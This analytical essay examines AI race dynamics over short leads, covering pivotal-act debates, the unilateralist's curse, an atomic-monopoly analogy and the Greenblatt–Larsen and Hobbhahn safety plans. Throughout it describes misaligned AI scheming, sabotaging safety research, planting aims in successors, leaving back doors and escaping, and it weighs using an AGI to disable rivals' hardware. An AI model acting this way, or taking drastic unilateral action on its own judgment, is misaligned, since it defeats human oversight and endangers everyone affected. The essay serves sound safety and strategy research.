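Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three companies going from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If they race, they take 18 months and have a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that binds all three, they take 69 months and the chance is about 4%. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from another group's scenario, so they are not estimates of the real risk. The more useful result is that if only one company adopts the slower pace, its rivals slow down only part of the way, and the industry gets only part of the benefit. This suggests that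 a developer should not count on a rival to halve its pace.

In the simple experimental race in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants also based their choices partly on what their opponent had just done, and those who were behind were more likely to choose unsafe development. A game is weak evidence about companies, but if followers behave like this, a developer that pulls ahead may gain time and face a more dangerous rival. In the small model, this means a lower r and a higher q.

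### Timing without rivals

Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) asks how long to wait before launching superintelligence if waiting makes the launch safer. Its models include time and safety progress, which the 2013 race model lacks, but they have no rivals, only a single decision-maker who weighs the risk of a catastrophic launch against the deaths from age and disease that successful superintelligence might prevent.

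Bostrom assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average without superintelligence and 1,400 with it, if the launch goes well. These correspond to yearly death rates of m₀ = 1/40 and m₁ = 1/1,400. If launch risk falls at a proportional rate k per year, his basic model implies that people should launch when it reaches

(m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + k).

This is the small model's stopping rule, rq/(r + k), with ordinary mortality in place of the rival, so r = m₀ and q = 1 − m₁/m₀.

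A close and dangerous rival would eliminate the multi-year delays in his results. If launch risk starts at 20% and halves every year, then under his formula the best time to launch is after 2.6 years, when the risk has fallen to 3.4%. Replacing mortality with a rival that has an average wait of one year and a q of 40% raises that threshold to 24%. This is above the starting risk, so the best time to launch is immediately.

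He tests what happens if the world becomes more dangerous once AGI exists. Doubling the death rate to one in 20 a year shortens the best pause only modestly, but even the doubled rate is a small danger compared with a careless rival a few months away. He considers rivals only in his discussion. There he finds a pause in which the front-runner uses up its lead relatively attractive, because it needs no new regulator and ends by itself when a competitor catches up. But he adds that it is unclear who is ahead, and that any lead is only a few months long.

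In his more detailed models, he expects very rapid safety progress in the weeks or months after AGI arrives, because researchers can finally study the real system and use it in their work. Fast progress might continue for about another year before slowing. He therefore often favours reaching AGI quickly and then pausing briefly ("swift to harbor, slow to berth"). If he is right about the initial burst of progress, even a developer with a short window should do some safety work before any dangerous act. But the burst is an assumption that nobody has yet been able to check by measurement.

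His willingness to take risks also depends on whose interests he counts. He considers only people who already exist. In his simplest model, where the alternative is never to launch, launching raises their life expectancy as long as the chance of annihilation is below 97%. Someone who also cared about future generations could reasonably wait much longer.

### Parallel work, shared causes and uncertain numbers

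Running tasks in parallel helps a little. If the developer buys time during the first month of safety work instead of before it, the combined plan's risk falls from 20.3% to 19.4%, at an average wait of six months. In practice, the tasks would need the same chips and few people who can check the results, so the gain could be smaller.

Risks that share a cause matter more. The small model treats the risks of the safety work and the protective act as independent, but the same possibly misaligned system does both. It could sabotage the safety work and leave the developer believing that the act's risk is 5% when it is still 20%. If this happened half the time, the careful plan's risk at an average wait of 12 months would be 25.4%, clearly worse than the quick plan's 21.6%. At 60 months the careful plan would still be better, with a risk of 16.4% compared to 20.3%. A developer in a hurry therefore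 has to consider both whether it has time for safety work and whether it can trust the results.

The rival's system may have the same problem. If alignment is hard, both q and the risk of the developer's own act are probably higher than expected. The quick act would then be most dangerous when stopping the rival matters most.

The average wait is also unknown. Suppose it is equally likely to be six months or 60, and q is 40%. Averaging each plan's risk over the two cases gives 19.8% for the careful plan and 21.7% for the quick one. The careful plan has the lower average because it is more than ten points safer if the rival is far away and only about seven points riskier if the rival is close. A developer that instead averaged the two monthly rates would plan for a wait of about 11 months and choose the quick plan.

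The developer can also change its plan as it learns more. In one of Bostrom's models, nobody knows at first how risky the system is, and the best policy is to launch early if it keeps passing safety tests and to wait if it keeps failing. A developer could respond to news about its rival in a similar way, starting with the careful plan and switching to the quick one if the rival seemed about to launch. It would need at least a month's warning, because even the quick act takes that long.

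## Does a short window justify one decisive act against rivals?

In the previous section's model, the quick act ended the danger from careless rivals whenever it worked. Writers on AI safety call this a pivotal act, and they have argued for years about whether any real act could do it and whether a developer capable of one should carry it out. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, makes the best-known case for needing one in his essay *AGI Ruin* (2022). His usual example is burning all GPUs, the chips that train and run AI systems. He uses it to indicate how much power an effective act would need, not as a plan.

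The argument has five steps:

1. Soon after one developer has an AGI that could cause a catastrophe, others will have one too.
2. At least one of them will be careless with it.
3. Laws, treaties, persuasion and better defences will not stop that developer in time.
4. The leading developer's AGI can.
5. Using it for this purpose is less dangerous than waiting.

If all five steps are true, the leader should act while it is still alone. A short window makes steps 1 and 3 more plausible. It does not support step 4, and it weakens step 5 because the leader has less time to find out whether its system is safe. Most people in this debate assume that the leader has already aligned its AGI. If the system might be misaligned, the last two steps are much harder to defend.

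Yudkowsky also rules out the compromise of using a weak, harmless AI to stop every other AGI project. *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022) quotes him as writing, "There are no pivotal weak acts." Stopping those projects takes a lot of power, and if a harmless system could do it, people could probably do it already without AI.

### The least dangerous thinking

A developer that accepts the argument still has to choose an act. Yudkowsky proposes a rule for this in *Minimality principle*, an entry in Arbital, an online encyclopedia of alignment that he helped to write. Each increase in the first AGI's power makes it a little more dangerous, so it should carry out the least dangerous plan that prevents the next AGIs from destroying the world six months later. By this rule, the best plan is the one that needs the least dangerous thinking from the AGI, even if another plan involves fewer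 actions that look risky.

For example, a campaign to persuade governments to ban dangerous AI looks mild, because the AGI only produces words. But to win over dozens of governments in a few weeks, it would have to be extremely good at predicting how people react to what it tells them, and a system with that skill could also talk its operators out of switching it off. Designing a machine that destroys chips looks much more violent, yet the AGI might manage it with engineering alone. (Yudkowsky thinks that tiny machines sent out to hunt for GPUs would still be needlessly hard to align, since they would have to work in a very complicated environment.)

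The same rule applies to how the AGI searches for solutions. An AGI that searches within one field is safer than one that searches every field for any means of reaching its goal. Arbital accepts that the broader search may sometimes be necessary, but recommends that it be rare and visible to the programmers, who should have to give permission and check the results before the AGI continues.

Nobody can yet measure how dangerous a line of thought is, so people can disagree about which plan is minimal. One suggestion in the comments on *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* is to copy the brains of trustworthy people into computers and let them think for a thousand subjective years. A reader who liked the idea pointed out that an AI capable of the neuroscience this requires would have to be fairly general. The rule also ignores how other people respond, and a government that has just lost its data centres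 will not care how narrow the attacker's thinking was.

Minimality, the preference for the plan that needs the least dangerous thinking, doesn't by itself favour a decisive act, because it applies only to plans that would work in time. With ten years, the minimal plan might be to design chips for verifying a treaty. With six months, step 3 has already excluded that plan as too slow, so most of the disagreement is about step 3.

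### How dangerous are the rivals?

Step 1 is the best supported. Yudkowsky guessed that two years after one actor could destroy the world, five more would be able to. The leads of seven weeks to eight months described earlier suggest that the first of those five would gain the ability well before the two years were up.

Simple arithmetic supports step 2. If each of five rivals independently had a 20% chance of being careless, there would be a 67% chance that at least one was. But the leader is also an AI company, and if one in five AI companies is careless, the leader should consider that it may be careless too.

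A careless rival would not necessarily cause a catastrophe. A reader of the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022) asked why a safe leading AGI couldn't protect people while other projects continued. It could help make vaccines against engineered viruses, shut down any AI that actually attacked, and help rivals reach agreements. A company with the best AI might also grow faster than the others without attacking anybody. The reader later conceded that safety work takes time and money, so less cautious projects might overtake the leader anyway.

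The risk a developer should accept depends on how well such defences would work. Yudkowsky thinks AGI on the present path will almost certainly kill everyone, so he would accept a system that carried out the decisive act with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. Someone who put the danger from rivals at 40%, as in the previous section's model, would consider an act with a 50% risk of catastrophe worse than doing nothing.

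### Can anyone else stop them in time?

The AI researcher Andrew Critch wrote *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* after hearing a version of the argument from dozens of people. He agrees that AGI could cause human extinction, and that if other projects continue, one of them will probably build an unsafe system. He denies that the first company to build a safe AGI should therefore use it to destroy everyone else's hardware. He argues that this inference overlooks the possibility that someone else could stop the unsafe projects.

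Critch expects a company to develop other startling capabilities before it reaches AGI. The company can demonstrate them to influential outsiders who did not believe they were possible. Those outsiders can then help regulate the technology, so the company would not have to do everything by force at the last minute.

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, replied in the comments by citing gain-of-function research, in which scientists make pathogens more dangerous to study them. Everyone understands why a plague is frightening, and no huge industry depends on the research, yet frightening demonstrations had not led the world to ban it. He saw no reason to expect AI demonstrations to achieve more, since AI's dangers are harder to notice and its profits are enormous. Yudkowsky was blunter: "Go get gain-of-function banned, even, that should be vastly simpler." Critch admitted that he might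 bet on Yudkowsky's side, but thought it unproductive to give up on mainstream institutions.

The comparison with viruses may be too pessimistic. Another reader observed that a dangerous virus mainly threatens individuals, while an AI that could overthrow a government threatens the people who write the laws. About a year later Wentworth conceded that he should probably lose some credit for his prediction. Governments still hadn't banned advancing AI, and he didn't expect them to, but they had moved slightly closer to stopping it.

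Critch's word "fallacy" seems too strong. As one of his readers on the Effective Altruism Forum wrote, supporters of a decisive act have usually considered asking the United Nations or national governments for help and concluded that these institutions would not act. That forecast may be wrong, but it is most likely to be right when there is little time, because outsiders need months or years to go from a startling demonstration to an enforceable rule. A company that starts looking for allies with ten weeks left has therefore missed most of the benefit of Critch's approach.

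In his second post, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch separates the result from the way people reach it. He agrees that humanity needs a large change of course, but would prefer many institutions to bring it about in stages. His example is an "AI immune system" made up of a far more secure internet and a network of devices that use electromagnetic pulses to disable computers that appear to be running rogue AI. This would be a pivotal act if one company imposed it all on the world, but a pivotal process if some companies designed the devices and various states chose to install them. Critch thinks the process is safer because it doesn't change the whole world at once, and easier because it doesn't make everyone else think they are about to be attacked.

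Yudkowsky answered that the example sounded milder only because it was vague. He asked who would run the pulse emitters, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what would happen to countries that refused. He wrote that he had used the phrase "burn all GPUs" in order "to be frank about these things being scary". Other readers objected that software able to recognise a rogue AI would probably be complex enough for the AI to hack, and that an American system might have to attack equipment in China or Russia if it detected a rogue AI there.

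Yudkowsky is right that sharing out the work doesn't remove the coercion. If one country refuses to install the devices, the others must either force it or leave a gap. But a shared process gives people more chances to stop a bad plan. A state that distrusts the devices can refuse to install them until an engineer has taken one apart, whereas the victims of a surprise attack can only object afterwards. These checks take time, so "safer" can mean two things here, as one of Critch's critics pointed out. A shared process is less likely to cause a disaster itself, but if it is too slow, a disaster from another cause may become more likely.

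### What the plan does before anyone acts

Critch also objects that intending a decisive act does harm for years before anyone can carry it out. In his first post, he asks the reader to imagine running an organisation that plans to shut down all other AGI projects by hacking them, physically destroying their hardware, turning the public against them, or threatening them with any of these. Its staff must be willing to treat the rest of the world as an adversary. Other institutions will notice and stop cooperating. As the organisation grows, employees will know each other less well and start to suspect colleagues who question the plan. If they ever get a powerful AGI, they will feel pressure to use it quickly, before competitors can defend themselves.

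Rivals would also react to the plan, which is unlikely to stay secret because employees move between companies and take knowledge of it with them. A rival that expects an attack on its data centres has a strong reason to finish first, and to take more risks along the way. In the 2013 race model from the previous section, this amounts to greater enmity between the teams, which made a disaster more likely in nearly every case. Critch adds in his second post that the chief executive of the company planning the attack would have to worry about its own staff. Someone willing to violate other companies' property for the greater good might leave with the AGI on a thumb drive and use it against the company.

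Critch wants humanity to have ways of disabling hardware in an emergency, for example if an AGI has escaped onto the internet, but he thinks AGI companies are the wrong people to prepare them. An attack on other people's property is frightening even when humans plan it, and an AGI that designs the attack may be deceptive in ways its developers don't understand.

Wentworth replied that listing the harms of a unilateral plan settles nothing unless they are compared with the harms of the alternative. Critch answered that Wentworth was judging the act without the intentions that lead up to it. Wentworth still believed that, even allowing for how others would react to the intention, aiming for a unilateral act was several orders of magnitude more likely to succeed than trying to get the major governments to act together. He thought this outweighed all the harms Critch had listed. Another reader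 doubted that the intention would matter much, since companies already had plenty of reasons to race.

Critch's objection is strongest against a company that adopts the plan years in advance, because that leaves time for fear to spread and for competitors to respond. A company that first considers the act ten weeks before a rival's launch avoids most of these problems, but it will not have prepared for the act or tested its AGI on anything similar.

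One reader suggested building a safe AGI, asking the world's governments to act, and shutting down other projects unilaterally only if the governments refuse. It is hard to decide what counts as a refusal. A company that expects a rival AGI within weeks may treat a slow answer as one, and governments that know about the fallback may see the request as a threat.

### Could the first AGI do it?

One of Critch's readers argued that burning every GPU would not be enough, because governments would regard the company that did it as an enemy. If the company could not defend itself, they would destroy it, rebuild the chip factories and carry on in a more hostile world. To prevent this, the company would need an AGI that could defeat every army on Earth, and it might have to become a world government. Wentworth agreed that burning the GPUs would not count as a pivotal act unless something also stopped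 people from making new ones.

*"Pivotal Acts" means something specific* criticizes using the term for anything that delays AGI by a few years or decades. An attack that sets rivals back by one year is a time-buying task, however dramatic it looks. The developer takes most of the risks of a decisive act but will face the same problem a year later, with rivals who now expect another attack.

In the previous section's figures, doing nothing carries a 40% risk of catastrophe and the quick act carries a 20% risk. If the act avoids causing a catastrophe but fails to stop the rivals, the 40% risk remains. As a rough estimate, the act then lowers the total risk only if it has at least a 38% chance of permanently stopping them. If a failed attack makes the rivals more reckless and raises the remaining risk to 60%, it needs at least a 58% chance.

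Seth Herd, in *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* (2024), doubts that the first AGI could reliably stop rival projects. If AI improves gradually, the first AGI will not be able to invent swarms of chip-destroying machines. It would have to hack existing projects and then monitor the world closely enough to prevent new ones. That could fail or escalate into nuclear war, and the people in charge might lose their nerve. A government would be more likely to try, but with a greater risk of nuclear escalation.

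Herd is just as worried about what happens if nobody tries. More and more groups would control self-improving AGIs, and eventually somebody might order one to hide, secretly build factories, make itself more intelligent and attack when ready. Herd compares this to a prisoner's dilemma with many players and only one round, in which whoever attacks first probably wins. Humanity has survived a similar standoff with nuclear weapons, but only nine countries have them, and he expects the number of AGIs to keep growing. The winner might well be one of the worst people, because decent people would hesitate to give the order.

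A reader objected that these two claims conflict. If the first attack wins, the first AGI can carry out a decisive act after all, and if it can't prevent others from building new AGIs, the attacker hasn't won for good. Herd replied that a successful act could still be very difficult and bloody, and that people might put it off until it was even bloodier. This removes the contradiction but weakens his first claim, since he now treats the early act as dangerous rather than impossible.

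After discussing the post, he changed his forecast. He now thought the danger of letting AGIs spread was so obvious that the first groups to control one would probably attempt a decisive act, even a risky one. He hoped they would declare a worldwide halt to AGI development, share the benefits so that other governments would accept the halt, and enforce it with as little violence as possible.

Herd assumes throughout that the AGI follows orders. A developer that cannot be sure of this has another reason not to act early. Gradual progress makes its position worse, because the system available during a short lead may be too weak to stop the rivals, and by the time the developer has a strong enough one, the rivals may be close behind with systems that can resist it. Waiting for a more capable AGI also means relying on one that humans understand less well. A short window is therefore not enough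 reason to act. The developer would also need good evidence that the act would work and that its own system would not cause the catastrophe, and a short window leaves little time to collect that evidence.

### The most optimistic developer decides

Some of Critch's critics agree that nobody should found a company to carry out a decisive act, but think that good people who find themselves able to carry one out should do so. One of them proposed simply comparing the risk of acting now with the risk of waiting, and asked whether there was any reason to expect teams to get that comparison systematically wrong.

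Even if no individual team is biased, one of them could still act when it would be better not to. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider several agents who all want the common good and can each take a step that affects everyone. If each follows its own judgement, somebody will take the step more often than is best, because it takes only one agent to act, and that will be whoever has the highest opinion of the idea. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, compares this to an auction, where the winner may have paid too much, since everyone else thought the item was worth less.

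Suppose a decisive act is equally likely to raise or lower the chance of avoiding a catastrophe by five percentage points. Each developer estimates the effect, and their errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of ten points. A developer acts if its estimate is above zero.

| Who can set off the act | Chance of it if harmful | Chance of it if helpful | Average gain, in points |
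| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One developer | 31% | 69% | 1.0 |
| Any one of five | 84% | 99.7% | 0.4 |
| A majority of five | 17% | 83% | 1.6 |
| Any one of five, if its estimate is above 11 points | 25% | 80% | 1.4 |

If five developers decide independently, and each would reject a harmful act more than two-thirds of the time, there is still an 84% chance that at least one of them carries it out. Step 1 of the argument for acting is that others will soon have the same capability. The more convincing that step is, the more developers might act by mistake.

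A single leader doesn't entirely escape the problem, because it can reverse a decision to wait but not a decision to attack. If it reviews the decision every month for five months and makes an independent error each time, the chance that it carries out a harmful act at some point is also 84%.

Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity that would discourage agents from acting alone. One version is a majority vote, which does best in the example. But a vote is hard to use here because the other developers are the targets and would vote against the act even if it were good for the world. A developer could consult a government or a few independent scientists, but a surprise attack has to stay secret, and each additional person makes a leak more likely. The remaining option is for the developer to require a much larger estimated benefit before acting. In the example, a developer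 that knows four others could also act should require an estimate of about 11 points, more than twice the benefit the act can really have.

In practice, developers' errors would be less independent than this, because developers read the same research and may consult similar AI systems. If they all make the same mistake, a vote or a higher bar will help less. The curse also has a benefit, since with five developers, someone is almost certain to take a helpful act. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* defends people who act without permission, and notes that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not clearly support their principle. But when many of history's useful mavericks failed, others could correct the damage, and nobody could count on that after a failed attack on every rival AGI project.

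### The American atomic monopoly

The United States was once the only country with a decisive weapon, the atomic bomb, and knew that its monopoly would end. After the bombing of Hiroshima, most experts thought the Soviet Union would need four or five years to build its own bomb, according to *Winning and Losing the Nuclear Peace*. General Leslie Groves, who had led the American bomb project, and Vannevar Bush, a senior official overseeing wartime research, expected it to take around twenty years. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, four years after Hiroshima.

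A preventive war is fought against a country that poses no immediate threat but may pose one later. *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950* (Gentile, 2000) describes how seriously some American officials took the idea. In a secret memo, Admiral Ralph Ofstie recommended a preventive war fought largely with nuclear weapons. General Orvil Anderson, who ran the Air War College, taught that destroying an enemy's air power before the enemy could use it was a form of defence. In December 1947, a board that had evaluated the atomic tests at Bikini concluded that offensive measures would be the only generally effective defence, and that the country must be ready to use them first. The Joint Chiefs of Staff bracketed the relevant paragraphs and sent the report to the White House so that President Truman could consider them carefully.

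Historians disagree about how close preventive war came to being American policy. An essay on the history website Bunk claims that the leading figures of Cold War foreign policy considered it fundamentally un-American. Robert Jervis notes in his introduction to an H-Diplo/ISSF roundtable (2012) that Marc Trachtenberg, whose *A "Wasting Asset"* covers American strategy after 1949, believes the impulse was stronger than many scholars think. Both views can be right if the idea was common among planners but unacceptable to the people who could order it, as Gentile's evidence suggests. Truman wrote in his memoirs that many in the military had favoured preventive war, but he dismissed the idea: "You don't 'prevent' anything by war except peace."

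The case for preventive war against the Soviet Union was very similar to the case for a decisive act against rival AI developers. Supporters argued that the Soviets would soon have the atomic bomb and might use it without warning, and that the United States could strike first only for a few years. The weak point was step 4. In 1949 the Harmon Report, a study for the Joint Chiefs, estimated that atomic attacks on 70 Soviet cities would destroy 30 to 40% of the country's industry but would not break the population's will to resist, and might even strengthen it. The United States could have begun a preventive war, but it had no good reason to expect bombing alone to end the Soviet threat.

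Some American officials still thought time was running out after the United States lost its nuclear monopoly. In 1950 NSC-68, a secret review of American strategy, warned that the Soviet Union would be able to launch a devastating surprise attack within four or five years, according to excerpts published by the Nuclear Museum. That August, a year after the Soviet test, Navy Secretary Francis Matthews gave a speech calling for a willingness to start a war "to compel cooperation for peace". Anderson recommended preventive war in an interview soon afterwards. The Soviet Union got its weapons, but the surprise attack never came. This is one case, and luck may have played a part, but it is a good reason to doubt that a rival's arrival leaves no further chance to prevent a catastrophe.

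The differences from the nuclear case strengthen the argument for a decisive act in some ways and weaken it in others. Soviet leaders could decide not to use their bombs, and the threat of retaliation gave them a reason not to. A misaligned AGI could cause a catastrophe that its owners never intended, and threatening them would not prevent it, so waiting could be more dangerous than it was in 1949. An AGI might also offer a way to disable rivals without killing anyone, which would remove one of the strongest reasons for restraint, though the risk of retaliation would remain. However, anyone using an AGI this way would have to worry that it was pursuing its own aims, a risk American generals did not face with their bombs.

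The most important difference may be how the United States made the decision. Ofstie, Anderson and Matthews could only argue for war. When Anderson did so in public, the head of the Air Force removed him from his post. The decision belonged to an elected president, who had years to consider it and did not share their view. If five AI companies each had the means to attack the others, any one of them could start a conflict, and its leaders might have to decide in a few weeks, partly on the advice of the system they were thinking of using.

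## Which tasks should come first when the lead is several months?

A developer that decides against attacking its rivals still has to choose what its AGI should do before they arrive. How much it can attempt depends on how long it has. The safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, describes five situations, starting with the one in which people are most willing to deal with misalignment:

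| Plan | Who is willing to act | Time for safety work | What they can attempt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Governments, in close international cooperation | About ten years | A slow, controlled rise in capability with heavy spending on safety |
| B | The US government | One to three years | A concentrated safety effort |
| C | The leading company | Two to nine months | Safety work followed by a quick handoff, possibly a "janky" one |
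| D | A small team inside a company | Very little, with limited computing power | Some safety research and a plausibly safe handoff |
| E | Almost nobody | Practically none | Persuading people to care |

In a handoff, AI systems take over nearly all safety research, the development of their successors and the strategic decisions. Greenblatt estimates the risk of AI takeover at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E, according to an AI-generated abstract of the post, which is the only source used here for these figures. The gap reflects more than the value of time, because a world that manages Plan A also has cooperating governments, far more money for safety and no careless rival about to deploy.

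Most of the leads measured earlier, from seven weeks to eight months, fall roughly within Plan C. Greenblatt thinks most effort should go into improving Plans C and D, where a lot depends on the staff and leaders of AI companies.

### A plan for one to twelve months

The most detailed proposal for a lead of this length is an alignment roadmap that Greenblatt and Thomas Larsen published in 2026 alongside AI 2040, a scenario about a slower route to superintelligence. They assume that a responsible company is 1 to 12 months ahead. They also assume that its leaders will make large sacrifices to avoid an AI takeover, such as slowing down for several months, but still lean towards pressing on.

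Greenblatt and Larsen call the roadmap a very rough draft and expect real companies to do something much less reasonable. They concede that a misaligned AI takeover is arguably the most likely outcome even for a company that follows their advice. They would sometimes go ahead despite a substantial risk, because they think waiting carries a higher risk from outside the company.

The plan has four phases. The first, preparation, has already begun. It lasts until AI triples an AI company's research labour or can do nearly everything a fairly senior research engineer did in early 2025. Before then, AI systems are too weak to threaten humanity directly or to transform safety research.

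In the second phase, the company gets as much safety work out of its AI as it can. The systems are now capable enough that scheming, in which an AI deliberately deceives its developers to pursue other aims, is plausible and dangerous. The company still keeps making its models more capable.

During the pause that follows, the company stops raising the general capability of its systems and spends most of its lead making them trustworthy, though it can still improve narrow skills that safety work needs. The pause ends with the handoff to the AI systems, and the company keeps part of its lead in reserve because they will need some time afterwards. In the fourth phase, the AI systems are in charge of dealing with competitors and building safe successors, so the people at the company no longer need an overall strategy.

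### Why pause so late?

Greenblatt and Larsen would normally start the pause at minimum handoff capability, the lowest level of general capability at which a handoff could work if the system were also aligned. At this level the AI can do all the research and safety work that people at the company do, though it may need training to do it well and may be misaligned.

Their main reason is that a lead is a limited number of calendar months, and the company gets more out of each month if it has better AI to help. One of the roadmap's estimates puts numbers on this. If AI multiplies the labour going into AI research by x, it multiplies safety research by only about x^0.6, because safety results are harder to check and the field is more confused about what it is looking for. This gives the following values for a three-month pause:

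| When the company pauses | Speed-up of AI research labour | Speed-up of safety research | What three months are worth at today's speed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start of the second phase | 3 times | 1.9 times | 6 months |
| AI codes better than any human | 15 times | 5.1 times | 15 months |
| Top of Larsen's range for minimum handoff capability | 100 times | 15.8 times | 4 years |

The bottom row is probably too generous because, according to the roadmap, safety research will fall further behind once people have trouble supervising so much work. Larsen is also very unsure where minimum handoff capability lies, and his 80% range for the speed-up at that point is 5 to 100 times.

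A late pause also lets researchers study the kind of system they are worried about. Bostrom favoured reaching AGI quickly and then waiting because he hoped for the same benefit. The argument for a late pause further assumes that precautions keep the danger fairly low until the company reaches minimum handoff capability, compared with the danger afterwards.

The curve from the first section gives a rough idea of how much risk would be acceptable to reach a later pause. If a year of safety work at today's speed counts as one year on the curve, and λ is 0.5, a three-month pause at the start of the second phase gives a 21% chance of alignment, and the same pause at the 15-fold speed-up gives 47%. The later pause is then better unless reaching it carries more than a 54% risk of catastrophe. But a stronger system may take more work to align. If it takes twice as much, the acceptable risk drops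 to 21%, and if it takes more than 2.6 times as much, the later pause is worse even if reaching it carries no risk.

These numbers make the early pause look better than it is in one respect, because a system below minimum handoff capability can't take over the company's work, however well aligned it is. After an early pause, the developer would still have to deal with the stronger system and would have no lead left.

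The opposite mistake is to keep increasing capability past minimum handoff capability in the hope of even faster research. Greenblatt and Larsen expect human understanding to limit the pace of research by then. A smarter system would produce results faster than people could check them, so the company would have to hold it back until people caught up.

### What would move the pause?

A company might have to stop sooner because it can no longer be confident of controlling a more capable system. Greenblatt and Larsen consider this a fairly natural place to stop, but they think a company with a lead of only a few months would probably minimize total risk by accepting some danger at this stage and saving its time for the handoff.

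With a longer lead, the company would not have to make this choice. If it had 12 months, it could stop early for three months, continue to minimum handoff capability, and still have most of its lead for the second stop. The roadmap treats such a long lead as unlikely. In a separate online discussion, two researchers who disagreed about most of the prospects for alignment both put the chance of a lead longer than a year at about 25%.

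Bad security can also favour an early slowdown. Suppose domestic rivals have agreed to hold back, and a foreign rival makes most of its progress by stealing the leader's models and methods. If the leader slows down, there is less to steal and the rival slows down too, so the leader gives up almost none of its lead. Greenblatt and Larsen suggest that in this case American companies might advance at the speed China could manage without stealing. They would then have the most time possible before the handoff, and might never need a clear pause.

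The company would also have reason to pause later if it had a method it trusted to prevent scheming in systems well above minimum handoff capability, or if it could control those systems and needed smarter AI to make progress in its research. The same is true if it wanted something other than a handoff, such as whole brain emulation, running copies of human minds on computers so that people can work at the speed of AI. The roadmap's very tentative guess is that this would take three to five years of enormous effort even with powerful AI, which makes it almost hopeless in Plan C.

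Finally, the safety team may have no power to stop the company from training stronger systems, and under Plan D the company does so whatever the team thinks. The team may then have to wait until one of those systems can finish even the basic preparations for a handoff.

Once the pause has started, its length depends on the same kinds of news. Signs that the AI is scheming, or that preparing the handoff is harder than expected, are reasons to extend it, while evidence that a rival is closer than expected is a reason to shorten it. If both appear at once, the roadmap's only guidance is to judge which risk is growing faster.

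### What should the AI work on first?

Greenblatt and Larsen put safety research first because the plan ends with the company giving its AI systems control over their own successors. This handoff will come soon, and if those systems are misaligned, success at every other task will be worth very little. The research includes studying models that researchers have made misaligned on purpose, finding out how training shapes an AI's behaviour, and building tests of whether the handoff is likely to go well.

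A misaligned system would also badly want to sabotage safety research. The roadmap's list of threats ranks this sabotage second, behind AI systems secretly planting their own aims in future models. Escape from the company's computers ranks only fourth, because most of the computing power is inside the company and an escaped system would have to find more elsewhere. So safety research comes first mainly because the company needs it so much, rather than because it is a safe task.

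The roadmap puts security work in the same top category but calls it scary, because the AI could leave itself a back door. The AI doing this work must either be under reliable control or be too weak to plausibly scheme. This is a good reason to do as much of the security work as possible early, with weaker models, even though safety research matters more overall.

Time-buying tasks become a high priority once AI is good at them. Several proposed ones, such as developing weapons or ways to verify a treaty, may need much more capable AI than the company has at the start of the second phase. Showing governments what current systems can do, and how they misbehave, can begin earlier. This ranking is consistent with the small model in the third section, in which buying time should come first only if it is quick, fairly safe and quite effective.

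Some people would rank time-buying higher. In the discussion mentioned above, the more pessimistic researcher considered it extremely unlikely that AI systems of roughly human ability could keep a runaway process of self-improvement aligned. He thought using them to coordinate a longer pause would be much easier. The more optimistic researcher doubted this, because buying ten years might be much harder than buying two, and aligning a slightly more capable successor might be easier than either. That successor could then align the next one or find a better way to buy time. A developer that agrees with the pessimist should start buying time as soon as its AI can help with it, while one that agrees with the optimist can wait.

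The next item on the roadmap's list is better reasoning on the fuzzy tasks described in the first section. AI systems tend to be worst at these tasks because training rewards what people can measure, and they are already good at producing philosophy that sounds right but is wrong. Both the safety research and the handoff depend on better reasoning of this kind, and a system that reasons well about safety could be ready for a handoff at a lower level of general capability. But training for it could also speed up AI development in general, so Greenblatt and Larsen recommend it only with care.

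The company shifts more of its work to direct preparation for the handoff as the pause approaches. Protecting the rest of the world, for example against engineered viruses and cyberattacks, is a lower priority than under Plans A and B, because under those plans the world lives with dangerous AI for years before anyone hands over control. Under Plan C the handoff comes within months, so the company should probably do only the protective work that is easy and needs few resources.

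If the company catches its AI scheming, the roadmap recommends reconsidering every current use of the system, informing the public, keeping records good enough to convince a suspicious outsider, and using the evidence to argue for Plan A. But Greenblatt and Larsen think it quite plausible that governments would still fail to arrange a slowdown. The company might then catch its systems scheming repeatedly and keep using them, far from the careful ordering it had planned.

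### How do other plans differ?

Marius Hobbhahn, of the safety organisation Apollo Research, published a plan in 2025 for an even less accommodating company. He assumes that the company expects to build AGI by 2027, that it will accept his advice as long as this delays it by no more than three months, and that nobody will stop racing.

Like Greenblatt and Larsen, he wants the first AGIs to work mostly on safety. He lists alignment, control and security research as their main jobs and does not include buying time. Most of his plan concerns what people must do before those systems exist. The first of its two layers covers readable AI reasoning, close monitoring, a better understanding of scheming, capability tests and strong security. He puts research into the fundamentals of alignment only in the second layer because he thinks it is too risky to bet on solving them within two or three years.

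Hobbhahn argues that a company should start security work early. Some defences that it will need around the time AI automates its research may take years to build, so they won't seem urgent until it is too late. He would also like the company's security staff to have each new model about three months before the public does, so that one of its first uses is finding weaknesses in the company's own systems.

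In Hobbhahn's example, the first AGIs compress 100 years of human safety research into less than a year, a speed-up of more than 100 times. The roadmap's average forecast is about three times for the period before AI codes better than any human, and its formula gives about 16 times even at the top of Larsen's range. If the lower numbers are closer to the truth, a company that follows Hobbhahn's plan could do everything on his list and still have only a small part of the research he expected by the time it builds the next system.

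A reader complained that the plan ignored governments, and argued that if they might still step in, it would make sense to work on getting them involved and making their involvement useful. Hobbhahn welcomed a companion plan for that case. Another reader disputed his claim that leaving out any item in the first layer would very likely end in catastrophe, since readable reasoning and monitoring might be enough to stop the first useful systems from scheming successfully. Hobbhahn conceded that he had meant only that the remaining risk would be more than humanity should accept.

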